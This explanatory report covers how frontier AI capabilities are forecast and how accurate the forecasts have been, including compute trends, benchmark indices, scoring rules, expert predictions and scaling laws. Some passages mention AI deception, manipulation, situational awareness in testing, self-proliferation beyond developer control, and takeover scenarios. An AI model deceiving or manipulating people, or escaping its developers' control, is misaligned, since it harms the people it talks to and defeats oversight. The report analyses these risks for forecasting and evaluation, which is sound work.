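# Forecasting the next capabilities of frontier AI models, and how reliable the forecasts have been

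## What a capability forecast is and how its accuracy is measured

An AI capability forecast is a prediction about what AI models will be able to do by some future date, or once developers have trained them on a larger scale. Researchers, AI companies and forecasters regularly make such predictions, and governments and firms rely on them to plan rules, investment or staffing. Predictions about the next generation of models often concern their ability to persuade people and to carry out long tasks that need planning. "Capability" here means something a model can do under stated conditions, such as with certain tools and a time limit. The same model may do much less in everyday use.

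### How developers make a frontier model

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. Most are large language models, which are neural networks that take in text, produce text, and have a huge number of adjustable numerical settings. The first stage of training is pretraining, in which the network predicts the next piece of a text, and software compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts the settings to improve it. This process repeats over trillions of words. The pretraining loss measures how badly the network predicts text it was not trained on, so lower is better. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. It grows with the size of the network and the amount of text, so ten times the compute might mean a network about three times as large, trained on about three times as much text.

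Post-training comes next and shapes how the model reasons and behaves. Some of it uses examples of good answers or people's ratings. A growing part is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program checks each result, and the training software strengthens whatever patterns led to success. This works best on verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check, such as writing code that must pass tests. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's 2026 model announcement, describes the model as the product of years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend).

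Developers can also spend more computation when a model answers. Since September 2024 they have offered reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and the same trained model can do better or worse depending on how much working the user pays for. In an extreme case, Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, took about 44 minutes per task at its highest setting on a collection of tests run by the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis. It wrote 275 million tokens (pieces of text) in the process, against a median of 72.8 million, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. A forecast about "the best model" is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies the setting and the budget.

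### How long the next order of magnitude takes

Forecasters often predict that an ability will appear at "the next order of magnitude of scale", which means a tenfold increase in training compute. How soon that increase comes depends on how fast training compute grows. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research organisation Epoch AI updated on November 5, 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times.

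If training compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, it takes 12 / log₁₀(*g*) months to grow tenfold. That is about 20 months for *g* = 4, 17 months for *g* = 5, and 15 months for *g* = 6. The top models of 2026 were trained with roughly 10,000 times as much compute as those of 2020, which amounts to about four tenfold increases.

The computing power used in frontier training runs has grown about 5 times a year, but that growth may slow. Part of it has come from training for longer, and Epoch AI estimates that the length of frontier runs has risen about 1.4 times a year since 2020. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and on current trends developers will reach that limit around 2027. Without the contribution from longer runs, growth would fall to about 3.6 times a year and a tenfold rise would take nearly 22 months, unless developers made up the difference with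 more chips. Chip supply is a more distant constraint. The leading laboratories have been growing faster than the world's supply of AI chips, and Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more directly on chip production once they hold a much larger share of that supply. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5 times a year. If training runs grew only at that rate, each tenfold rise would take about 30 months.

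As of July 2026, the largest training run with a known compute figure was for xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimated took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so if the trend holds, a run ten times as large would be due around the end of 2026. Outsiders may not be able to tell when it happens, because companies now rarely publish their training compute.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

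To find out how much of the progress comes from scale and how much from elsewhere, one needs a common measure of ability that lasts for years. Single benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) do not last. Models reach the top of most of them within one to three years, as Epoch AI notes, and from then on the scores no longer separate a good model from a better one. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, gets round this by joining many benchmarks into one scale, 41 of them in the version that Epoch AI's *Overview* covers. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out in full, resembles one from educational testing, where pupils who sat different exams still need comparable marks. Every model has a capability *C*, and every benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score is

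1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

so a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Software then finds the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best fit all the published scores together.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with a slope of 0.08, the expected score rises from 39% for a model at 140 to 59% for a model at 150. On the puzzle test ARC-AGI, which has a steeper slope of 0.21, it rises from 25% to 72%. Extending the ARC-AGI curve gives expected scores of about 99.4% for a model at 170 and 99.8% for a model at 174, a difference too small to measure. The index constantly needs harder benchmarks because existing ones become saturated in this way.

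Epoch AI scales its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, and there is no maximum. Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). That was higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. The overall score can hide differences between domains. At its release, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, but 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Developers can also tune a model to do well on particular benchmarks, in which case the index overstates what the model can do.

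The index is still good enough to show that scale is not the only source of progress. By Epoch AI's count, the best score rose by 6 points a year among models that do not reason at length before answering, and has risen by 14 points a year among reasoning models. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 less than a month later. It made R1 by giving the same pretrained network more reinforcement learning. R1 scores 139.7 and V3 scores 133.1, a difference of more than a year's progress at the rate for non-reasoning models.

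Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found the same break in two other measures, one of mathematics and one of the length of tasks that models can finish. It could not determine which change was responsible, because heavier reinforcement learning, more computation at answering time and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months. A fourth measure, built from WeirdML, showed no speed-up, though it has only about a year of data from before the reasoning models. The three measures that showed a speed-up draw heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Forecasters should therefore be cautious about extending the faster trend from long coding tasks to persuasion, which a computer mostly cannot check.

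"One more order of magnitude" can mean ten times the pretraining compute, ten times the compute of all training stages together, or ten times the *effective* compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Effective compute grows faster than the raw count of operations as long as algorithms keep improving. A forecaster who does not specify which meaning they intend leaves the predicted date uncertain by months or years.

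### Four kinds of claim

People use the word "forecast" for claims that need different kinds of evidence. The simplest kind of forecast predicts a benchmark score by a certain date. Suppose somebody had predicted that the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would pass 90% before the end of 2026. Anyone could check that prediction by looking up the result, which OpenAI reported as 98% for GPT-6 Astra.

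Other forecasters choose an achievement and predict when it will happen, such as the year an AI system can first do everything a software engineer does. Most of the difficulty with these forecasts is in describing the achievement, because two careful readers can disagree for years about whether it has happened.

A claim about an ability "at the next scale" predicts what a model will be able to do if someone trains it with, for example, ten times the compute, but not when that will happen. The claim is usually based on a scaling law, a fitted curve that relates training compute to pretraining loss. It is hard to check even when the ability appears, because the new model will usually also have had newer post-training and more time to answer, so the reason given for the prediction may still be wrong.

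Effects in the world, such as jobs lost, products sold or votes changed, depend on what people do with a model, and high benchmark scores do not guarantee them. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own office. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it sets for an employee. A forecaster could have predicted both models' index scores exactly and still misjudged how well they would do these tasks.

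### Turning a vague sentence into a question

Nobody can mark the prediction "Larger models will be much better at long-term planning" right or wrong, because it does not specify which models count, how long "long-term" is, how often the model must succeed, or by when. If a model in 2027 plans a week of programming well but a week of travel badly, the forecaster and a critic could reasonably disagree about whether the prediction was correct.

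A version with the gaps filled would be: "By December 31, 2027, METR will have published a 50% time horizon of at least 100 hours for some model." METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models, and the 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. This forecast has a threshold, a deadline and a named judge. Settling such a question by a rule fixed in advance is called resolution. However, a time horizon on software tasks is narrower than "planning", so the more precise question may miss part of what the forecaster had in mind.

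Even a precise forecast question can become ambiguous if the measure it relies on changes. Epoch AI refits its whole index whenever new results come in, so a model's score can change without a new test. One of its tables lists GPT-5 nano at 138.8 and another at 141.1. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that Epoch AI also changed the index's statistical method in November 2026 to get better-justified margins of error. A forecast question about whether a model will pass 170 points should name the edition of the index and the date on which to read it.

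### Scoring probabilities

Since nobody knows the future, a careful forecaster gives a probability and not a plain yes or no. The usual way to mark it is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. Take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and square it. A forecaster who gave 70% to an event that happens pays (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it does not happen, the cost is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. The final score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. (Some tournaments add up the gaps for "yes" and "no", which doubles every number.)

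A forecaster who answers 50% to every question gets a Brier score of 0.25 without knowing anything, so that is a natural baseline to beat. Because the score squares each error, it also penalizes overconfidence. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. One who says 95% to sound sure has an expected score of 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50%.

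Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the events a forecaster rated at 70%, about 70% should come true. Calibration is useful, but it doesn't show that a forecaster can tell which events are more likely. If three in ten questions in a tournament resolve "yes", a person who answers 30% to every question is perfectly calibrated without distinguishing between any of them.

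For quantities and dates, forecasters give intervals. Epoch AI expects training runs to reach the nine-month limit around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. Across many such forecasts, about 90% of the intervals should contain the true value. A single miss proves little, and a forecaster can avoid misses by making the intervals uselessly wide, so a measure of accuracy has to account for width too.

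Trend lines are also tested by how far off they were. Epoch AI compared eight candidate curves by fitting each one to only the early data, measuring its typical error on later data, then adding one more observation and repeating the process. The main measure was the error over the following six months. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, did best on three of the four measures. But a forecaster in mid-2024 could not have drawn the line for reasoning models, because the first such models came out that September. Tests on past data can show which curve fits, but they are weaker evidence than a prediction recorded in advance.

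### Why ten questions may count as two

A good score on a handful of questions may be luck. If ten independent events each have a 70% chance of happening, five or fewer will happen about 15% of the time, making a perfectly calibrated forecaster look overconfident.

AI forecasts are even harder to judge because the questions are rarely independent. For example, two forecasters might estimate whether AI will pass a set threshold on each of ten benchmarks by New Year's Eve. One expects fast progress and gives each a probability of 80%, while the other gives each 40%. If a single strong model comes out in November and passes all ten thresholds, the first forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.04 and the second gets 0.36. The first seems to have done better on ten separate questions, but the release of one model decided them all.

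If the scores on *n* questions all have the same correlation *ρ* with one another, a standard formula gives their average about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent questions. With a correlation of 0.5, ten questions are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to just under 2. A capabilities index is based on benchmark scores rising and falling together, so a high correlation is the natural assumption for questions of this kind. Adding more benchmarks to a one-year contest therefore does little to separate skill from a lucky guess about the overall pace of progress. Forecasts from several years help more, as do questions that do not all depend on the next big release.

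## Which abilities experts have said would come next, and why

Most of what experts have said about the next abilities of AI models can't be given a Brier score, because they gave no probability and often no date. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, observed that public debates about AI "rarely culminate in precise, falsifiable forecasts". The statements are still evidence of what informed people expected at the time. Many also include reasons, which readers can judge before the outcome is known.

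### A list of abilities to test for

In May 2023 a group that included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic published a list of dangerous abilities that future models might have. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, named nine:

- cyber-offence
- deception
- persuasion and manipulation
- political strategy
- weapons acquisition
- long-horizon planning
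- AI development
- situational awareness, such as a model's knowledge of whether it is in testing or in use
- self-proliferation, meaning that a model escapes its developer's control and runs copies of itself elsewhere

They defined a persuasive model as one that is effective at shaping people's beliefs, even towards untrue ones, and can get people to do things they would not otherwise do. By their definition, a model capable of long-horizon planning can make plans with many interdependent steps and adapt them to unexpected obstacles or adversaries, even in unfamiliar settings and without much trial and error.

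Both definitions cover several skills, and a model could have some without the others. It could be good at changing a stranger's opinion about a tax but poor at talking an employee into handing over a password. It might also carry out a week of programming but fail the part of the planning definition about unfamiliar settings. The entry on AI development is even broader, ranging from building new AI systems from scratch to making human developers significantly more productive.

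Shevlane and colleagues wrote that future systems "may" show such abilities, and they attached no dates or probabilities to the nine entries. They drew up the list to help developers know what to look for, because earlier models had turned out to have abilities their developers neither intended nor foresaw. The list is almost impossible to prove wrong, since an ability that never appears would stay on it. It is better evidence that, by mid-2023, people at three competing companies agreed that both persuasion and long-horizon planning were plausible enough to test for.

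### Steinhardt's forecast for 2030

The following month, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt went further and put numbers on many of his expectations. In *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (Steinhardt, 2023), he preferred to measure how fast each quantity had been growing and extend the trend, adjusting for anything likely to speed it up or slow it down. He argued that most people instead take the best current model and add whatever improvements feel reasonable, which produces forecasts that are too low in a fast-moving field.

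Steinhardt applied this to an imaginary model, "GPT2030", trained with about 10²⁸ operations. That is 33,000 times the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and about 20 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. He expected GPT2030 to be superhuman at programming, hacking and mathematics. His median guess was that it would work at five times human speed, with a range of 0.5 to 20 times. He also estimated that the computers used to train it could run enough copies to do 1.8 million years of human-speed work, with a range of 400,000 to 10 million. Both ranges run from the 25th to the 75th percentile, so he expected the true value to fall outside them about half the time. He added that they were probably too narrow.

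A few of his predictions are precise enough to check. He gave a 50% chance that the 2030 model would beat the median member of a university mathematics faculty on five theorems picked at random from a named journal, solving more of them and working faster. He gave a 40% chance that a general-purpose model would be able to assemble a scale-replica Ferrari by itself.

He was more guarded about long tasks. Models in 2023 could write only a few thousand tokens of reasoning before they got "stuck" and stopped producing good work. He expected reliability to improve but remain limited. His "very rough" guess was that the 2030 model would run for several human-equivalent days before somebody had to reset or steer it. If the model worked at five times human speed, a person would have to check on it every several hours.

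Steinhardt argued that a model might become very good at manipulating people in conversation, or at writing news articles that sway opinion, because it could practise so much. A model that talks with a million people at once gains a million hours of conversation, or 114 years, in one hour. All its copies can share what any of them learns, because they run on the same parameters. Con artists get good at deceiving people by practising on hundreds of victims, and a model could practise on far more. Steinhardt made this conditional on the model using its conversations to learn manipulation, and he gave no probability that it would.

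### Altman on persuasion

On October 25, 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on social media that he expected AI to achieve "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", as quoted in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*. He added that this might lead to some very strange outcomes. A week later, Fox News' *Artificial intelligence can minimize hackers' damage to critical infrastructure* reported that he had not elaborated on what those outcomes might be.

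Altman predicted an order of events but gave no date. His prediction would be wrong if AI became superhuman at general intelligence before persuasion, or at about the same time. To check it, people would have to agree on what superhuman persuasion is. Altman might have meant better than an average person, a professional campaigner or anyone alive. He did not specify whether the human and the machine get the same time and the same audience. A model that talks to millions of people could change more votes than any canvasser and still be less convincing in each conversation.

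Two years later, Altman described a different worry in *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), an interview on the economist Tyler Cowen's podcast, Conversations with Tyler. He said most thinkers about AI safety fear either that bad people will misuse AI or that a misaligned AI will deliberately take over. Altman found it scarier that models could "accidentally take over the world". If everybody talks to the same model, and it keeps learning from those conversations, it might subtly convince people of something without anyone intending it.

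The 2025 worry does not depend on superhuman skill. Shifting the opinions of hundreds of millions of people slightly in the same direction could change what a society believes. An experiment that measures how much one conversation shifts one person's opinion is therefore direct evidence about the claim in the 2023 post, but only weak evidence about the 2025 worry. Cowen was less concerned because, as a professor, he finds people hard to persuade, and Altman hoped Cowen was right.

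### Why models might handle longer tasks

The main argument that models will handle longer tasks is that reinforcement learning can reward a whole attempt at a task, not just the next piece of text. Suppose a model has to fix a bug in a large program. It reads some files, guesses at the cause, changes the code, runs the tests, sees them fail and tries something else. If the tests then pass, training strengthens the patterns that led to the fix, including the habit of dropping a wrong guess.

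In March 2025, the writer Benjamin Todd expected reinforcement learning and three other factors to keep driving AI progress through 2028. The others, which Todd (2026) lists again in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, are pretraining, extra computation at answering time, and agent scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and files and lets it keep working through a task. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* argues more generally that once performance on a task has begun to improve substantially with scale, it tends to keep improving predictably. This gives forecasters some confidence about long programming tasks once models have begun to improve at them, but it is little help with abilities that have barely begun to improve.

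Long tasks also produce a lot of text, such as plans, code, error messages and notes on what has already failed. A model's context window limits how much text it can take into account at once, so a larger window lets it use more of its earlier work. Steinhardt noted that windows had passed 100,000 tokens by mid-2023 and were growing. Making fewer errors per step also helps, because one unnoticed mistake in a long chain of dependent steps can spoil everything after it.

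Each of these arguments is open to doubt. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the result, and few programs can check whether somebody has organised a conference or handled a difficult supplier well. Longer tasks also give fewer results to learn from, because a week's work may end in a single pass or fail. A model with a larger context window may not use everything in it. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks several hundred specialists for forecasts every month. Experts who answered the survey in its *Wave 2* (2025) raised "context rot", in which a model makes worse use of its context as the context grows. One respondent expected superhuman performance in closed, formal areas such as mathematics and code, but thought that reasoning about the "messy open world" would probably need new kinds of model.

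Todd (2025), in *The case for AGI by 2030*, argued that better performance requires exponential growth in investment and in the research workforce, which at current rates will start to hit limits around 2030. He concluded that by about then AI would probably either reach human-level general ability or start improving much more slowly.

Steinhardt expected models to first take over work that meets three criteria: it draws on skills where models are strong compared with people, any outside data it needs can be collected quickly, and it either breaks down into parts that a model can do reliably or has clear, automatic feedback. Mathematics meets these criteria easily, as do much of hacking and large parts of machine-learning research. A forecaster who accepts the criteria would expect models to become able to do long tasks in one field after another, not in all fields at once.

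Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Shevlane's list, disagreed in a comment on the essay. He predicted that once a model could work reliably for a day across many different tasks, what it had learned would carry over to longer ones, and it would very quickly progress to tasks lasting weeks, months and years. Steinhardt's "several days" and Kokotajlo's rapid jump are both reasonable extrapolations from different views of what stops a model after a day. If the model lacks a general skill, such as noticing that a plan has gone wrong and repairing it, then once it has that skill it can use it in the second week as well as on the second day. If longer work keeps bringing new kinds of difficulty, each increase in length will require separate progress.

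### Why models might become more persuasive

The simplest argument is that a model with more knowledge can answer more objections. Someone who doubts a vaccine or a pension reform usually has particular objections, and a persuader needs the facts that answer them. Steinhardt pointed out that GPT-4 scored 86% on a large set of exams in subjects such as law, medicine and philosophy, and he thought its knowledge was probably broader than any living person's. Knowledge should matter less in disputes over values or loyalties, where the two sides may already agree on the facts.

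Training on human ratings may also make models more persuasive. Raters tend to prefer answers that are clear and sound convincing, so post-training strengthens these qualities even if developers don't intend to make the model persuasive. But raters may also prefer answers that agree with them. A model trained on such ratings could become very good at telling users they are right, which is unlikely to change their minds.

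Altman told Cowen that he wants OpenAI's assistant to connect to all of a user's services and get to know the user over their life. An assistant with years of someone's messages could choose its arguments and timing better than a stranger could. But knowing a person well does not automatically reveal what would change their opinion.

A model can easily repeat conversations many times, both to reach more people and to practice. Steinhardt's argument relies on the practice, and its weak point is the lack of feedback. A con artist finds out immediately whether the victim has paid, but a chatbot rarely learns whether a user later voted differently, so a million hours of conversation may contain very little that it can learn persuasion from. Selling and fundraising should be easier to learn than political persuasion by Steinhardt's own test of clear, automatic feedback, because a payment leaves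 a record.

Trust could work in either direction. Altman said on Conversations with Tyler that users consistently rated ChatGPT as their most trusted technology product from a big company. He also said that people trust other people far more than they trust an AI, even when that is irrational, and that many would want a human doctor even if the AI doctor were better. He gave no figures for either claim. Experiments on real conversations are much better evidence here than any of these arguments.

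### Company targets and the dates given in 2026

As of late 2026, OpenAI had set the most specific public target. In an October 2025 livestream, Sam Altman said the company was working towards an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). On September 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met the first goal by its own measurements and was "making strong progress" towards the automated researcher by March 2028.

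OpenAI defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had earlier described it similarly, as a system to which one could delegate tasks "that would take a person a few days", according to Hvylya's *OpenAI sets September deadline for its first autonomous AI research intern*. Neither description includes a success rate, so a system that finished one in five such tasks would fit, as would one that finished nearly all of them. Because OpenAI set the goal, worded it and judged the result, its announcement is weaker evidence than an outside body's ruling on a fixed question would be.

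The wording of the 2028 target varies more. Harvey described an AI that can handle entire research projects autonomously. Hvylya described a system of many agents for problems too large or complex for people alone, and Fortune (2026) described a system that could set its own research questions. OpenAI's own post describes a researcher that works "under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment. A system could meet OpenAI's description in March 2028 without meeting the other three.

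A target also differs from a forecast because the company can affect whether it is met. OpenAI can spend more on it or hold back. The company wrote that it does not yet know how to get safely all the way to AI that improves itself, and that it would slow or stop development if it could not make its systems safe enough. It had already paused some reinforcement learning that summer. If March 2028 passes without an automated researcher, outsiders may find it hard to tell whether the models lacked an ability or the company decided to wait.

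In the 2025 interview, Altman also saw "a chance" that GPT-6 would be able to do new science, where GPT-5 had shown only tiny glimmers. He expected AI to run 85% of a whole division of OpenAI within "some small single-digit number of years". He did not expect GPT-6 to have the kind of unwritten knowledge of a foreign country that OpenAI gets from human experts before it does business there. Company leaders rarely predict what a model will not do, and such predictions are useful because they can err by underestimating the model.

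Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, has forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, defining it as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His expected date moved closer during 2026, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), from the Chinese news site known in English as The Paper. In April he thought AGI was very likely within five years. In June he expected it in three to five years, give or take a year, and in October he expected it in two to three. Counting from each statement, the latest likely date moved from the spring of 2031 to the autumn of 2029 in six months. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* pointed out that exactly how his forecast changed is in dispute, because other outlets reported longer timelines from earlier in the year.

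Hassabis has proposed testing for AGI by training a system only on what people knew by 1911, then seeing whether it can derive general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. The test has a clear outcome, but it covers only one extraordinary feat of physics. Passing or failing it would not establish whether a system is good at running a project or persuading a voter.

Hassabis and his DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg are two of the three directors of the DeepMind Institute, which Google DeepMind launched in September 2026 to publish essays on AGI. In their launch essay, the directors wrote that current systems still fail at some basic tasks but that "we expect those gaps to be closed soon" (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). Legg told the *Financial Times* at about the same time that it was too early to declare that AGI had arrived. He also thought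 a proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to slow the release of frontier models was worth considering. Such a slowdown would delay public access to new capabilities, even those the laboratories had already built.

People outside the companies tend to give later dates. In April and May 2026, LEAP asked its members when most of them would agree that AGI exists. The survey defined AGI as an AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported that the median expert gave an 80% chance of that happening before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. That is about two decades after Hassabis's window. The two definitions differ, but neither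 is obviously easier to meet, so most of the gap is probably disagreement about the pace of progress.

Company leaders, unlike outsiders, see models months before release and know what their next training runs will cost. They also have a reason to sound confident, because investors and recruits respond to the prospect of much more capable systems. *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that several leading companies have the stated goal of matching or surpassing people across most cognitive areas. When leaders of these companies predict such systems, they are therefore predicting that their own projects will succeed.

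### The limitations that experts expect to remain

LEAP has also asked which weaknesses will last. Its staff asked panelists to list AI's cognitive limitations in their own words, then turned the most common answers into a forecasting question for the next survey, according to *Introducing LEAP*. In August and September 2025, 277 experts answered that question by forecasting what percentage of the panel's experts would agree, at the end of 2030, that each of seven limitations was still serious in the best AI systems.

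| Limitation | Experts' central forecast | Middle half of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognition (knowing what one does not know, and learning new skills) | 55% | 30–70% |
| Embodiment (acting in the physical world) | 50% | 30–75% |
| Generalization to unfamiliar tasks | 50% | 25–60% |
| Hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) | 35% | 20–60% |
| Shallow reasoning | 30% | 20–57% |
| Collaboration between AI systems | 30% | 10–40% |
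| Long-term memory | 20% | 10–40% |

These percentages are forecasts of how many experts will still call each problem a serious limitation in 2030, not the chance that the problem will remain. Suppose one panelist is sure that 40% of the experts will say this about memory, while another thinks 10% and 70% are equally likely. The second panelist's average is also 40%, though the two believe quite different things. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises how the panel handled a question of this type. One argument for such questions, raised in the discussion there, is that people may answer more honestly when asked what others will think.

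For long tasks, the most important difference in the table is between memory and metacognition. Most panelists thought that the memory problem could be solved, and the optimists pointed to databases and notes that a model can consult as it works. Some still saw a large gap between using such tools and working on the same problem for years, as an expert does. Few panelists were optimistic about metacognition. They argued that models cannot reliably correct themselves or tell when to hand a decision to someone else. One did not know how to solve this with reinforcement learning and thought that "serious fundamental advances are needed". If the panelists are right, a model in 2030 could remember everything it did on a month-long project and still not notice that it went wrong in the first week.

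Even so, the experts disagreed widely. For embodiment, the lowest tenth of forecasts were below 20% and the highest tenth above 90%. Members of the public, who answered the same question, hardly distinguished between the limitations, giving each one between 25% and 35%. None of the seven limitations directly concerns persuasion, and some may not make a model much less persuasive. For example, a model that states falsehoods as fact is an unreliable researcher, but it may still convince the people it talks to.

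## Predicting abilities from training compute

Most arguments that the next models will be better at planning or persuasion assume that a larger training run produces a more capable model. Researchers have thoroughly tested one part of this assumption, the relation between training compute and pretraining loss. Forecasters must then predict a particular ability from the loss, and most of the errors come from this second step.

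### The scaling law for pretraining loss

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. The loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that was always certain and right would have a loss of 0. Many researchers instead report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2.2 gives a perplexity of about 9, which means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing between 9 equally likely tokens.

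The simplest scaling law is

*L*(*C*) = *L*₀ + *a*·*C*^(−*b*)

where *C* is training compute and *L*(*C*) is the loss that a model trained with that much compute should reach. *L*₀ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, since nobody can know for certain how a stranger's sentence will continue. The other term is the avoidable loss. Its size depends on *a*, and *b* sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows.

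Suppose *L*₀ is 1.70, *b* is 0.15 and today's model has a loss of 2.20, of which 0.50 is avoidable. Ten times the compute multiplies the avoidable part by 10^(−0.15), or about 0.71, which leaves 0.35 and a total loss of 2.05. Another tenfold increase leaves 0.25 and a total of 1.95. Perplexity falls from 9.0 to 7.8 and then to 7.0. Each tenfold increase removes 29% of the remaining avoidable loss, so each step takes ten times as much compute as the last and lowers the loss by less.

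The value of 0.15 is realistic. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used a longer formula with one term for the number of parameters (the model's adjustable settings), *N*, and one for the amount of data, *D*:

*L* = *L*₀ + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Compute is proportional to *N* times *D*, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. As the budget grows, the best split makes both terms shrink at the same rate, which leads to the simple law with *b* = αβ/(α + β). *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) sets out the derivation. Hoffmann's team estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28, so *b* is about 0.15.

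An equally influential study from 2020 had concluded that parameters should grow much faster than data, and for a time developers trained models that were too large on too little text. Later researchers traced most of the disagreement to details such as how each team counted parameters and tuned its smallest models. A scaling law can therefore have the right form and still mislead developers if it is fitted poorly. The values of *L*₀, *a* and *b* can also change with the kind of data, network design and training method.

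### From loss to a task score

Few people care about the loss itself, so forecasters convert it into a score on some task. They usually fit an S-shaped curve like the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(*k*(*L* − *m*)))

Here *m* is the loss at which a model gets half the points, and *k* is the slope. On a multiple-choice test, the curve starts at the score expected from guessing instead of at zero.

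Continuing the example, let *k* be 30, and compare two possible positions for the midpoint.

| Training compute | Loss | Score if *m* = 2.0 | Score if *m* = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's model | 2.20 | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| 10 times as much | 2.05 | 18% | 1% |
| 100 times as much | 1.95 | 82% | 18% |

On a test with 200 questions, today's model would probably get none right under either curve, or perhaps one. A forecaster with only today's results could not tell which curve is correct, even though one reaches 82% after two tenfold increases and the other reaches 18%. The conversion works much better once some models start to succeed at the task.

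Errors in the loss forecast matter too. Suppose the forecaster knows that *m* is 2.0, but the predicted loss of 1.95 could be off by up to 0.02 in either direction, or about 1%. The score could then be anywhere from 71% to 89%. The same error would hardly change the score on the flat parts of the curve.

The curve also predicts the same score for models with the same loss, but their scores differ when they have had different post-training or are allowed to use different amounts of computation to answer.

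### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), a widely read paper, cast doubt on the whole approach. It collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. It defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. One example was simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers. Models in the GPT-3 family scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then scores rose sharply. If important abilities appear this way, forecasters cannot predict them from the results of smaller models.

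Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rule often creates the jump. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if all ten are right. If mistakes are independent, a model that gets 50% of tokens right will get 0.50¹⁰, or 0.1%, of answers right, which on a short test usually looks the same as zero. The score rises to 11% at 80% per token, 35% at 90% and 60% at 95%. Steady progress on single tokens therefore produces a score that stays near zero for a long stretch and then climbs steeply.

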